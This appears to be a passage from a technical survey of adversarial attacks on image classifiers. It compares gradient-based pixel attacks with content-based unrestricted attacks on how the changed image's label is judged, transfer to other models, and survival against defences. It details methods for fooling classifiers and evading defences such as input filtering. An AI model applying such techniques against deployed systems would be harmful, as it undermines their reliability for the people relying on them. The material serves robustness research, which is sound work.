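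Khine and colleagues also argue that taking differences expands the search space from $k$ dimensions, the size of the code, to as many as $2k$. Their proof gives this upper limit for differences between any two codes, but for a particular photograph $z_s$ is fixed and the attacker can vary only $z$, so the search still has at most $k$ dimensions. The cancelled reconstruction error explains the method's results more convincingly.

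After 5,000 queries, the altered pictures had an LPIPS below 0.01, far lower than IDATA's. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the perturbations were about a sixth as large as those of the best earlier methods. One autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked for photographs of places and faces. Because the changes are so small, the attack closely resembles a minimum-norm pixel attack that uses a latent space to choose its directions.

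## Whether the changed image still shows the same thing

A success rate depends only on the model's answers, so an attack that turned every photograph of a bagel into a photograph of a piano would score 100%. Only people can judge whether the original label is still correct, and asking them about thousands of images takes time and money, so most papers use a substitute. For pixel attacks, the substitute is a norm. For content-based attacks, it is usually a limit on the transformation and an automatic image-quality score.

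### Where the norm goes wrong

Even if no change within a norm budget altered the correct label, the budget would still exclude many larger changes that are harmless.

Few people would notice if a 224-by-224 colour picture of a black square, 100 pixels wide, on a white background were shifted one pixel to the right. But the shift turns 100 pixels along the square's left edge white and 100 pixels just beyond its right edge black. With values between 0 and 1, this perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible, and an L2 norm of $\sqrt{600}$, or about 24.5. Changing every value in the picture by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12.2. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) describes small rotations and shifts as "perceptually minor" departures from L-infinity perturbations.

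A change with a small norm can also alter what an image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. The L2 norm of this change was 19, less than that of the one-pixel shift above. They describe random noise of the same norm, added to the same photograph, as imperceptible. They also cite a perturbation of 16/255 in the L-infinity norm that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is another ImageNet class.

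On CIFAR-10, changes start to alter what people see in an image only well above the usual size limit. Tramèr and colleagues report that Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, reliably fooled human labellers with changes of 25/255, about three times the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues allowed. But some later defences aim to resist changes of 32/255, and a model that ignored every change of that size would ignore some that alter what people see.

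### Digits that change within the budget

The clearest evidence comes from MNIST, where researchers have trained models to withstand large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a small change to an image alters the label people give it but not the model's label. These are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, since the model errs by keeping its original answer.

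Their program slightly rotates and shifts training images of other digits and picks the one closest to a given test digit. It then moves the test digit towards that image within the budget. For the L0 norm, it groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters and tries applying only some of the clusters. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

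Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. The table shows how often at least 70% of the people who saw a digit agreed on a new label.

| Change | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The standard MNIST budget of 0.3, used by Mądry and colleagues, allows changes that turn one digit into another, although an attack that searches for the model's mistakes may not make such changes often.

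Results on the same images show that a defended model can keep the original label where people would change it. One model is proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples with that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, but correctness in it means matching the original label, even where people no longer choose that label. Adversarial training had a similar effect. Among the digits that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, and the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues agreed on none. These are small samples of very simple pictures, in which a few strokes decide the class.

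### Looking for a better distance

Some norms are better than others at measuring whether an image still shows the same thing. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) includes a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in the L2 norm. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives a larger L2 distance, 8.4, although the digit stays readable. The L-infinity norm ranks the two changes correctly, at 0.996 between the 7 and the 9 and 0.3 for the digit that stays readable. This helps explain its popularity, but the 7 and the 9 are both existing digits from the dataset. Like the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm fails on the digits that Tramèr and colleagues constructed, which lie between existing ones.

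They also prove that no simple replacement will work. A distance is aligned with human labels if any picture is always closer to pictures with the same label than to pictures with a different one. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a computer could label any new picture correctly by finding the nearest example. Constructing an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, which would have no adversarial examples.

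When a distance measure doesn't track whether an image still shows the same thing, any budget will exclude some harmless changes or include some that alter the content. If pasting in a pineapple has a norm of 19 and a harmless shift has a norm of 24.5, a budget of 15 excludes the shift, while a budget of 25 requires the model to classify the image as if the pineapple weren't there.

### Scoring how good a picture looks

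Content-based attacks are meant to preserve the label by keeping the image natural, for example by limiting the colour of the sky or using a generative model trained on real photographs. Keeping the image natural doesn't guarantee that the label is preserved, because an attack could turn a banana into a realistic lemon. It also isn't necessary, because a blue banana looks unnatural but is still a banana.

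Researchers usually measure naturalness with networks trained to predict how people rate photographs. Shamsabadi and colleagues used one called NIMA to evaluate ColorFool. The original ImageNet photographs averaged 5.23, and ColorFool's versions averaged 5.23 or 5.24, depending on the classifier attacked. Images from BIM and DeepFool, whose changes are much fainter, scored between 4.87 and 4.93. On photographs of places, ColorFool raised the average from 5.02 to about 5.2.

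The same results are a reason to distrust NIMA scores. Without its rules for skin, sky, water and vegetation, ColorFool produces colours that Shamsabadi and colleagues themselves call unrealistic, yet it scored between 5.23 and 5.25 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, SemanticAdv also scored higher than the originals, even though it shifts the hue of the whole picture. NIMA scores evidently fall more for fine noise than for implausible colour.

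Chen and colleagues (2023) report that images made with Adversarial Content Attack scored 5.54 on NIMA, an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 5.24 for ColorFool and 5.15 for the originals. The attack's images also scored better than the originals on four other automatic measures. They suggest that images polished by Stable Diffusion score well because the measures were trained on collections that include retouched photographs. But they also show cases in which the subject of the picture changed, and suspect that the automatic caption had described the photograph badly. They do not say how often the subject changed. Their success rate counts every misclassified image, so it would include any picture that lost its original subject.

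An aesthetic score cannot detect whether a changed image still shows the same thing, because it is computed from the altered picture alone, without the original or its label. A good photograph of the wrong object therefore scores as well as one of the right object. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in the contest they describe in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*. They scored early entries by success rate and by FID, which compares whole sets of pictures, and contestants could have done well on both by submitting unrelated photographs from the internet. The organisers therefore added LPIPS, which compares each picture with its original. That prevents wholesale substitution, but a small LPIPS distance does not guarantee the same label.

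### Asking people

Human studies avoid these substitutes, but in most studies of altered photographs, participants judge whether the picture looks real rather than whether it still shows the same thing. Song and colleagues tested the label directly by asking crowd workers which digit a generated picture showed.

*Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, CVPR 2022) describes an attack that uses gradients to change the pixels but limits the resulting changes inside a network. The attack first records how strongly each neuron in certain layers responds to ordinary images. A penalty then keeps each neuron's response close to its original rank among the recorded responses, so the response may change more where large variations are common. The paper reports a 95% success rate and states that people "cannot easily distinguish" the results from real photographs in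 a short time.

In the study behind that statement, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw an original image and its altered version for five seconds and chose the one that looked unreal. Three people judged each of 100 pairs for every setting of each attack. If people could not tell the difference, they would mistake the altered image for the real one 50% of the time. They did so 36% of the time for a version of the attack that had nearly 100% success against an adversarially trained network. With 300 judgements, chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than about 6 points, so people could tell these images apart more often than not. For a weaker version, the figure was 42%.

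The attack still did much better than competing attacks. A version of Bhattad and colleagues' colour and texture attack also succeeded on every image, but workers judged its pictures to be real only 4% of the time. None of these figures measures whether the original label still applied, because the workers never said what the pictures contained.

*SCOOTER*, the 2025 study of unrestricted attacks, has a stricter design. Its 346 participants first passed a colour-blindness test and a check that they could recognise edited images. Each then rated 50 original ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one attack on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images served as attention checks. Participants did not necessarily see both the original and attacked versions of the same photograph.

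*SCOOTER* counts the two averages as equivalent only if there is evidence that they lie within 0.2 points of each other. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference proves little, since the study may have been too small to detect one. The original photographs in the first experiment averaged only 0.92, so people were far from certain even about real pictures. To count as equivalent, an attack's images would have needed to average between about 0.72 and 1.12, with enough data to rule out a larger gap.

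None of the six attacks passed. They included SemanticAdv, cAdv, Natural Color Fool and Adversarial Content Attack. Images from Adversarial Content Attack had scored better than real photographs on every aesthetic measure. The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so the attacks may have had to change the pictures more than they would for an ordinary network.

*SCOOTER* requires an unrestricted adversarial example to keep its original label and to look unmodified, but its participants rated only whether images looked unmodified. An image can look modified and still be an adversarial example in the sense used here. For example, if everyone notices that a banana has turned blue but still calls it a banana, a model that calls it a bagel is wrong.

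### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest centred on the image's label. Defenders build a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers may submit any picture. A single confident mistake breaks the defence. The model must also be right on 80% of a private set of clean pictures, so it cannot abstain on everything. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

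Because the contest has no original image or norm to judge a picture by, it relies on human judges. At least three people examine each submission, and the picture is valid only if all of them answer "definitely yes" to one class and "definitely no" to the other. Judges are told that "definitely" means they are confident no other judge will disagree. The object must also be a real bird or bicycle, not a toy or a drawing, and fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. Defenders can appeal to a review board if they find a picture ambiguous.

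Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that this procedure makes it possible to accept arbitrary images. The choice of task also helps, because people are much less likely to disagree about whether an image shows a bird or a bicycle than about which of two breeds of sled dog it shows. Because the labels must be unanimous, the contest excludes borderline images, including some that most people would say the model got wrong. Every attack also requires human labour, so the rules limit each team to ten submissions a day.

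The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks: one with an L-infinity budget, one with an L2 budget, and a grid of rotations and shifts. In December 2019, a defence scored 100% on all three. Google's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* repository still describes the full contest as in preparation, so the unanimity rule has not yet been used in the open competition it was written for.

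### A pixel attack wins an unrestricted contest

The 2021 ImageNet contest used human judges in its final round. Five people compared each successful image with its original and voted on whether the meaning had changed. If the majority thought it had, the image scored zero. Otherwise, it received their average quality rating on a five-level scale.

Liu and colleagues won with a gradient-based pixel attack, although the rules set no norm budget. They chose a separate L-infinity budget for each picture, from 4 to 64 brightness steps, and raised it only until a held-out group of surrogate models gave the correct label a probability below 1%. Pictures that were easy to attack therefore changed very little.

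The winner's images averaged 2.85 out of 5, compared with 2.30 for the runner-up, which altered its images' frequency components. Combined with the final scores of 2,210 and 2,114, these averages imply that the winner fooled the target on about 78% of images and the runner-up on about 92%, so the winner came first because people preferred its images. The judges also changed the order of the other finalists. The runner-up had only the fourth-best automatic score among the top five teams in the previous round, though that round used different images.

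### No common budget

The contest could rank a pixel attack against other methods because people judged all the results on one scale. Published success rates seldom rest on a shared scale. PGD's budget limits how far each pixel value may move, ReColorAdv's limits how far each colour may move, and Adversarial Content Attack's limits the change to the starting noise of a diffusion model. Liu and colleagues use $\epsilon$ for the budgets of both their pixel attack and their style attack, but in the first it is a number of brightness steps and in the second it is a factor that multiplies the statistics of a network's features. These units can't be converted into one another, and researchers can raise the success rate of most attacks by loosening the limit.

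Measuring the changes in pixels does not settle which attack alters an image less, because the answer depends on the norm. Xu, Tao and Zhang compared BIM with the mildest version of their own attack on the adversarially trained network, where the two had similar success rates of 58% and 61%. BIM's perturbations had a larger L2 norm (14.5 compared with 6.7) but a smaller L-infinity norm (0.04 compared with 0.11).

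Human judgements provide a fairer basis for comparing attacks. Xu, Tao and Zhang tuned BIM so that people took its pictures for real about as often as those from the strong version of their own attack. BIM then succeeded on 37% of images, and their attack on nearly all. The colour and texture attack had matched their attack's success rate, but almost everyone recognised its pictures as fake. Two attacks with equal success rates may therefore differ in strength, since one may have changed the pictures far more than the other, or changed what some of them show.

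## Transfer to other models and survival against defences

An attacker who cannot query a model depends on transfer from a surrogate. Shamsabadi and colleagues introduced ColorFool, claiming that unrestricted changes transfer better than small pixel changes and are harder for defences to remove. Their results support this for the pixel attacks they tested, but they did not test the pixel attacks that transfer best.

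### ColorFool on unseen classifiers

The ColorFool experiments used 3,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers. ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 have similar designs. AlexNet is older and less accurate, classifying 51.7% of the clean photographs correctly, compared with 72.6% for ResNet-50. The table shows how often adversarial images made using one classifier changed the prediction of another.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 to AlexNet | AlexNet to ResNet-50 |
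|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| BIM | 12.3% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| BIM with translation averaging | 23.5% | 17.6% | 12.1% |
| ColorFool | 34.8% | 59.2% | 11.4% |
| SemanticAdv | 54.0% | 76.9% | 35.9% |

ColorFool's images built against ResNet-50 fooled AlexNet 59.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for BIM's. Its images built against AlexNet fooled ResNet-50 only 11.4% of the time, slightly less often than those from BIM with translation averaging. SemanticAdv, which shifts the colours of the whole picture, transferred best in every direction.

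Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that BIM fits its perturbation too closely to one network, and that ColorFool's random colours avoid this. The difference between transfer from ResNet-50 to AlexNet and transfer in the reverse direction suggests another explanation. ColorFool uses the surrogate only to decide when to stop, and its colour shifts grow with each try. ResNet-50 is harder to fool than AlexNet, so by the time an attack on it succeeds, the colours may have changed enough to fool AlexNet too. Attacks on AlexNet stop earlier, when the changes are still too weak to fool ResNet-50.

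If so, the 59.2% mostly reflects AlexNet's sensitivity to colour. One could check this by giving each photograph random colour shifts of the same strength, chosen without a surrogate, and counting AlexNet's mistakes. The ColorFool experiments did not include this control. They also did not match the attacks on visible change. ColorFool could alter colours strongly, while BIM and DeepFool made only faint changes.

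### A control with ordinary photo filters

The later FilterFool experiments came closer to a controlled comparison. FilterFool imitates a photo filter while fooling a classifier, so its images can be compared with those from the plain filter. Shamsabadi and colleagues showed 33 people pairs of such images, and in 83% of answers the participants saw no difference, so the visible change was nearly equal.

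A plain filter that enhances detail changed ResNet-50's prediction for 29% of photographs, and FilterFool's version, optimised against ResNet-50, changed it for all of them. When FilterFool optimised its images against ResNet-18 or AlexNet instead, they fooled ResNet-50 only 33.1% and 32.4% of the time, so most of the apparent transfer came from the detail enhancement itself. The optimisation added more with a logarithmic filter, which brightens dark areas. The plain version fooled ResNet-50 on 6% of photographs, and the transferred versions on about 15%.

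The same experiments included a stronger pixel attack than BIM, a single FGSM step towards the least likely class. It transferred better than ColorFool in four of the six directions, and ColorFool did better in the two where AlexNet was the target. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, the FGSM attack succeeded on 48.3% of images, compared with 34.6% for ColorFool. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, it succeeded on 26.6%, compared with 11.4% for ColorFool.

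Many of the transferred mistakes were also mild. In about half of ColorFool's successes on ResNet-18, the new label was in the same group as the original, based on FilterFool's 11 label groups, such as dogs or vehicles.

### Content-based attacks against each other

In 2023, Chen and colleagues compared their Adversarial Content Attack with eight other content-based attacks. The table shows the success rates of images made on ResNet-50, including their average success rate across nine other networks.

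| Attack | Search | On ResNet-50 | On the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Gradient | 99.1% | 14.6% |
| tAdv | Gradient | 99.0% | 26.0% |
| cAdv | Gradient | 97.2% | 32.0% |
| ReColorAdv | Gradient | 96.4% | 23.7% |
| Natural Color Fool | Random, then gradient | 91.4% | 41.9% |
| ColorFool | Random | 90.1% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial Content Attack | Gradient | 88.3% | 59.5% |
| SemanticAdv | Random | 88.0% | 36.4% |
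| ADef | Gradient | 55.7% | 9.1% |

The rates include the roughly 6.8% of clean images that the other networks already misclassified, so ACE added only about 8 percentage points and ADef about 2.

ACE and Adversarial Content Attack both follow gradients, yet their transfer rates differ by 45 points, so using gradients alone cannot explain poor transfer. Random search did not guarantee good transfer either. ColorFool, which uses it, did worse than four of the gradient attacks, and its 17.2% is far below the 59.2% it achieved on AlexNet.

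Adversarial Content Attack had its largest advantage on networks that differ from the surrogate. On MobileNet-v2, a small convolutional network, Natural Color Fool had a slightly higher success rate, 71.2% compared with 69.3%. On Swin-B, a transformer, Natural Color Fool fell to 19.8%, while Adversarial Content Attack fell only to 51.9%. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method transfers better because it searches among natural images, which does not depend on the classifier's design, and because the diffusion model contains attention layers like those in transformers.

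The size of the change to the pictures could also explain part of the result. The attack's average success on the other networks was between 54% and 60% with each of four surrogates. Some of its pictures looked very different from the originals or had lost their original subject, and most networks would misclassify such pictures regardless of the surrogate.

The comparison included only content-based attacks, so it cannot show whether they transfer better than pixel attacks. Part of Adversarial Content Attack's transfer comes from momentum, a technique from pixel attacks.

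### How pixel attacks learned to transfer

Plain iterative attacks can find weaknesses that only the surrogate has. Researchers have developed several ways to find perturbations that also work elsewhere.

An attack with momentum keeps a running total of the gradients and moves each pixel value according to the total's sign. Suppose the gradients for one pixel value over four steps are 3, −1, 3 and −1. BIM moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. The running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so an attack with momentum moves it up four times. Brief reversals in the gradient, which may be peculiar to the surrogate, don't change the direction of the attack.

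Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image before computing a gradient. Liu and colleagues applied it with probability 0.7 at each step and varied the size by up to 10% in either direction. The resulting gradients do little to strengthen a perturbation that works at only one size.

Translation averaging looks for a perturbation that works on slightly shifted copies of the picture. Shifting a picture roughly shifts its gradient by the same amount, so the attacker need not run the network on every copy. Averaging the shifted gradients is equivalent to blurring a single gradient with a small kernel $W$:

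$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

The asterisk stands for convolution, which replaces each gradient value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The resulting perturbation is smoother than BIM's.

Later attacks also search for broad peaks in the loss. Suppose the surrogate makes errors when a setting is between 4.0 and 4.2, and also when it is between 6 and 9. If both ranges are one unit higher for another model, an attack that uses 4.1 will fail on that model, but one that uses 7.5 will still work because the second range is now 7 to 10.

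Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested these methods under the same conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They made the adversarial images on ResNet-50 with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Their targets included seven other undefended networks and five defences: an adversarially trained network, a method that adds random noise, and three methods that clean the input. The table averages the success rates in each group.

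| Attack | Undefended networks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| FGSM | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Momentum | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| Momentum and input diversity | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| Momentum and translation averaging | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| MEF | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 82.0% |

MEF looks for broad peaks by sampling points around the current image. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies. In the ColorFool experiments, FGSM transferred better than BIM, although it fooled ResNet-50 itself on only 49.2% of images, compared with 99.6% for BIM. BIM was therefore a weak representative of how well pixel attacks transfer.

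Wang and colleagues found similarly weak comparisons among pixel attacks. Several recent methods transferred less well than older ones, and their developers could have missed this by choosing the wrong baselines.

This benchmark and the 2023 comparison both used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet images, and the true label as the reference. Both also tested four target models with the same names (MobileNet-v2, Inception v3, ViT and Swin). On these, Adversarial Content Attack averaged 59%. Pixel attacks averaged 19% with plain BIM, 33% with momentum, 49% with momentum and input diversity, 86% with MEF and 96% with OPS. The exact versions of the two transformers may differ between the studies, but that is unlikely to explain the 37-point gap between OPS and Adversarial Content Attack. The best current pixel attacks transfer better than the best content-based attack of 2023.

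Content-based attacks often make changes that people can see. In Shaar and colleagues' viewer study, people spotted images from GI-FGSM, a pixel attack with momentum, about as easily as those from the content-based latent attack. The latent attack transferred at about 89% from ResNet-50, while GI-FGSM averaged 44% on the seven undefended networks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The target models differed, but this comparison at similar visibility favours the latent attack. Both papers found that DiffAttack's less visible changes transfer less well, especially to convolutional networks.

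### Adding the same techniques to a content-based attack

Liu and colleagues applied momentum and input diversity to both a pixel attack and a style attack, which changes the statistics of a network's features. The original style attack fooled its surrogates on 54.2% of images and an unseen network on 12.4%. Adding the two techniques and setting a separate budget for each image raised these rates to 95.5% and 58.3%. With the techniques and a fixed budget, the transfer rate was 51.3%, so most of the gain in transfer did not depend on setting budgets individually. ReColorAdv, without these techniques, fooled the same unseen network on 9.1% of images.

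The corresponding pixel attack reached 69.4%. Adding Admix, which also takes gradients from copies of the image mixed with small amounts of other pictures, raised this to 82.5%. Pixel attacks therefore still did better on this undefended network.

Adversarially trained networks gave the opposite result. The table shows average accuracy on images transferred from the same surrogates, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

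| Target networks | Clean images | Pixel attack with Admix | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with adversarial training | 77% | 71% | 39% |
| Four others | 98% | 51% | 61% |

The style attack was stronger on all six adversarially trained networks, and the pixel attack was stronger on the other four. On five of the six, the transferred style images also did more damage than PGD with full access to the network and a budget of 4/255. This is the best evidence for the claim about defences, because the style and pixel attacks both used techniques that help transfer. However, their budgets have no common unit, since the pixel attack was limited to 20 brightness steps and the style attack to a factor of 3.5.

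### Filters that clean the input

A simpler defence filters the picture before the model classifies it. Bit reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. With three bits per colour channel, the levels are about 36 brightness steps apart, so rounding often removes a small change. A 3-by-3 median filter replaces each pixel's value with the middle value of the nine pixels centred on it. If one pixel rises from 100 to 140 while its eight neighbours stay at 100, the filter restores it to 100, but if all nine rise to 140, the centre pixel stays at 140. JPEG compression discards fine detail but mostly preserves smooth changes.

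This suggests that broad colour changes should survive filtering better than faint pixel patterns. In the FilterFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues tested each filter at several strengths on ResNet-50. The table gives the attack's success rate at the strength that worked best as a defence.

| Attack | Bit reduction | Median filter | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 34.6% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
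| DeepFool | 32.9% | 30.4% | 34.8% |
| BIM | 52.7% | 46.2% | 38.1% |
| FGSM towards the least likely class | 76.0% | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| FilterFool, logarithmic filter | 41.3% | 42.8% | 33.0% |
| ColorFool | 61.8% | 54.6% | 60.6% |
| SemanticAdv | 70.1% | 65.2% | 66.2% |

SparseFool, a pixel attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, suffers most from the median filter, as expected from the example. ColorFool and SemanticAdv survive all three filters better than BIM. But the one-step gradient attack survives bit reduction and the median filter better than ColorFool, and FilterFool's gentle logarithmic version does worse than BIM against all three. The size and smoothness of the change seem to matter more than the family of the attack.

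Some of these successes come from the filter rather than the attack. With one bit per channel, every attack in the experiment scored above 92%, because so few colours remained that the network could hardly recognise the picture.

Filters can also detect attacks. The detector classifies a picture before and after filtering and flags it if the output probabilities change too much. In the ColorFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues set each threshold so that it flagged 5% of clean pictures. On ResNet-50 and photographs of places, the combined filters missed 5% of the images made by BIM, 19% of those made by BIM with translation averaging, and 75% of those made by ColorFool. Translation averaging makes perturbations smoother, so the increase from 5% to 19% supports the explanation that smooth changes are harder to filter out.

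Wang and colleagues also found that translation averaging slightly reduced transfer to undefended networks but raised the success rate against DiffPure from 13.3% with momentum alone to 32.3%. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and removes it again with a diffusion model. OPS reached 88.9% against DiffPure, so a pixel attack can survive this kind of cleaning too.

The 2023 experiments also tested attacks against defences. Adversarial Content Attack, with a vision transformer as its surrogate, succeeded on 58.1% of images on average across eleven defences, almost the same as its 58.7% on undefended networks. Natural Color Fool, the next best, averaged 31.2%. The DiffPure defence raised the error rate of the network it protected from 6.8% to 15.4% on clean pictures and from 17.8% to 33.8% on ColorFool's images. These tables again included no pixel attack for comparison.

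### Defences trained on the wrong changes

ColorFool's most striking result came from a CIFAR-10 network with two defences. A modified loss trained the network to keep the features of each class close together and away from those of other classes, and adversarial training added images made with BIM to the training data.

| Training | BIM | SemanticAdv | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
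| Modified loss | 56.0% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Modified loss and adversarial training | 50.0% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

BIM's success rate fell by almost half, while ColorFool's stayed above 99% and SemanticAdv's rose. The modified loss, rather than adversarial training, caused most of BIM's decline. Changing the loss can make a network's gradients less useful to an attacker without reducing its mistakes, as Croce and Hein found with other defences, so a better gradient attack might have succeeded more often than BIM.

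Every attack ran directly on the defended network, so this experiment did not test transfer. ColorFool could keep sampling stronger colour changes until the network misclassified the image. Training had included BIM images but no adversarial colour changes, so the network's failure on these changes does not show that they are inherently harder to defend against.

### Training against content changes

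Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on kinds of image change that earlier defences had left out. Their attack combines changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and can add an L-infinity perturbation. Each of these five changes has a single setting, which the attack adjusts in steps that follow the sign of the gradient, as PGD does with pixel values.

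The attack also searches for the most harmful order in which to apply its five content changes. Order can affect the resulting image. For example, adding 0.2 to a pixel brightness of 0.4 and then multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.9, while multiplying first gives 0.8. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, applying the changes in random order left 59.7% accuracy, and applying them in the order found by the search left 44.2%.

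Hsiung and colleagues took networks that already had L-infinity adversarial training and trained them further on these combinations. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks under the attack that searches for an order.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Five content changes | Content and pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel changes only | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
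| CIFAR-10, content and pixel changes | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, pixel changes only | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, content and pixel changes | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Training on content changes roughly tripled or quadrupled accuracy under content-based attacks, compared with training on pixel changes alone. It lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only about a further 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet. Adversarial training can therefore work against content-based attacks, and their success against earlier defences was due in large part to what those defences trained on.

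Networks trained only on pixel changes were more vulnerable to content changes than ordinarily trained networks. Engstrom and colleagues had found the same for shifts and rotations of handwritten digits. Lower accuracy on clean pictures does not fully explain the difference, because on ImageNet the ordinary network kept 27% of its clean accuracy under the content attack, while the network trained on pixel changes kept only 14%.

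Hsiung and colleagues report signs of a trade-off between resistance to content changes and resistance to L-infinity perturbations. Their main tests used the same five kinds of change as the training, so they provide no evidence of resistance to a new texture or an edit made with a diffusion model. Training on ImageNet took about three days on 64 graphics processors.

Their results also show how much a defence's ranking depends on the attack. They compared the order of ten leading CIFAR-10 models from a public ranking of L-infinity robustness under AutoAttack and under the composite attack. The rank correlations were only 0.36 and 0.38 for the two versions of the composite attack, where 1 would mean the same order.

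Liu and colleagues' experiment gives another hint that training on varied pictures helps. One target model had trained on heavily altered images that kept their original content, but not on adversarial images. It retained 63.2% accuracy under the style attack but only 41.4% under the pixel attack with Admix.

### Models that connect images and text

*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tests transfer attacks on models that process both pictures and language. The task is retrieval, in which a model finds the text that matches a picture or the picture that matches a text. The paper's gradient attack used a transformer version of CLIP as the surrogate. It succeeded in 83.5% of text searches and 84.7% of image searches on a convolutional version of CLIP, and in 32.0% and 49.9% on ALBEF, a model from a different group. The two versions of CLIP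 have different architectures but were trained in the same way, which suggests that shared training can matter more for transfer than shared architecture. Transfer also depended on which model was the surrogate and which was the target, as it did between ResNet-50 and AlexNet.

Changing the task makes transfer harder still. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes perturbations that each work on many pictures. All the methods tested transferred notably less well when the attack moved from retrieval to captioning, or to locating the object a phrase describes.

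*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines elements of content-based and gradient-based methods by optimising a patch with a constrained texture. A single patch can push a model towards an answer chosen by the attacker on many pictures. The patches transferred better between four large vision-language models than between datasets, probably because the datasets contain different kinds of images.

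## Why researchers usually choose gradient-based attacks

Most published tests of a classifier's robustness rely on gradient-based pixel attacks. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* calls PGD the default in many evaluation pipelines, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack, which relies mostly on gradients, as the standard tool of the field's reference benchmark. Researchers prefer these attacks because a numerical budget makes results comparable, and because adversarial training needs an attack fast enough to run at every step. These practical reasons matter at least as much as the usual explanation, which is that gradient-based attacks are simple and varied. That explanation is only partly right, since some content-based attacks are also simple and most content-based attacks use gradients too.

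### Few parts to assemble

Anyone who can train a network already has most of what PGD needs. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out that the backpropagation used for training can also compute the derivative with respect to the input. The attacker only has to add a step size, a budget and a projection such as clipping.

The table compares PGD with two content-based attacks, ColorFool and Adversarial Content Attack.

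| | PGD | ColorFool | Adversarial Content Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra models | None | Segmentation network | Captioning model and Stable Diffusion |
| Information from the attacked model | Gradients | Predicted label | Gradients |
| Protection of the correct label | Norm budget | Colour ranges for four kinds of region | Limit on the starting noise, penalty on pixel changes |
| Main settings | Norm, budget, step size, steps, restarts | Number of tries, list of sensitive regions, their colour ranges | Denoising steps, prompt weight, embedding adjustments, noise limit, penalty weight, step size, attack steps |

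PGD has the fewest parts and Adversarial Content Attack has the most, but both follow gradients, so gradients don't explain PGD's simplicity. Gradient-based pixel attacks also vary in complexity. In *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020) call simplicity the key to FGSM's success. They contrast FGSM with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which by their count needs several starting points and at least three additional parameters.

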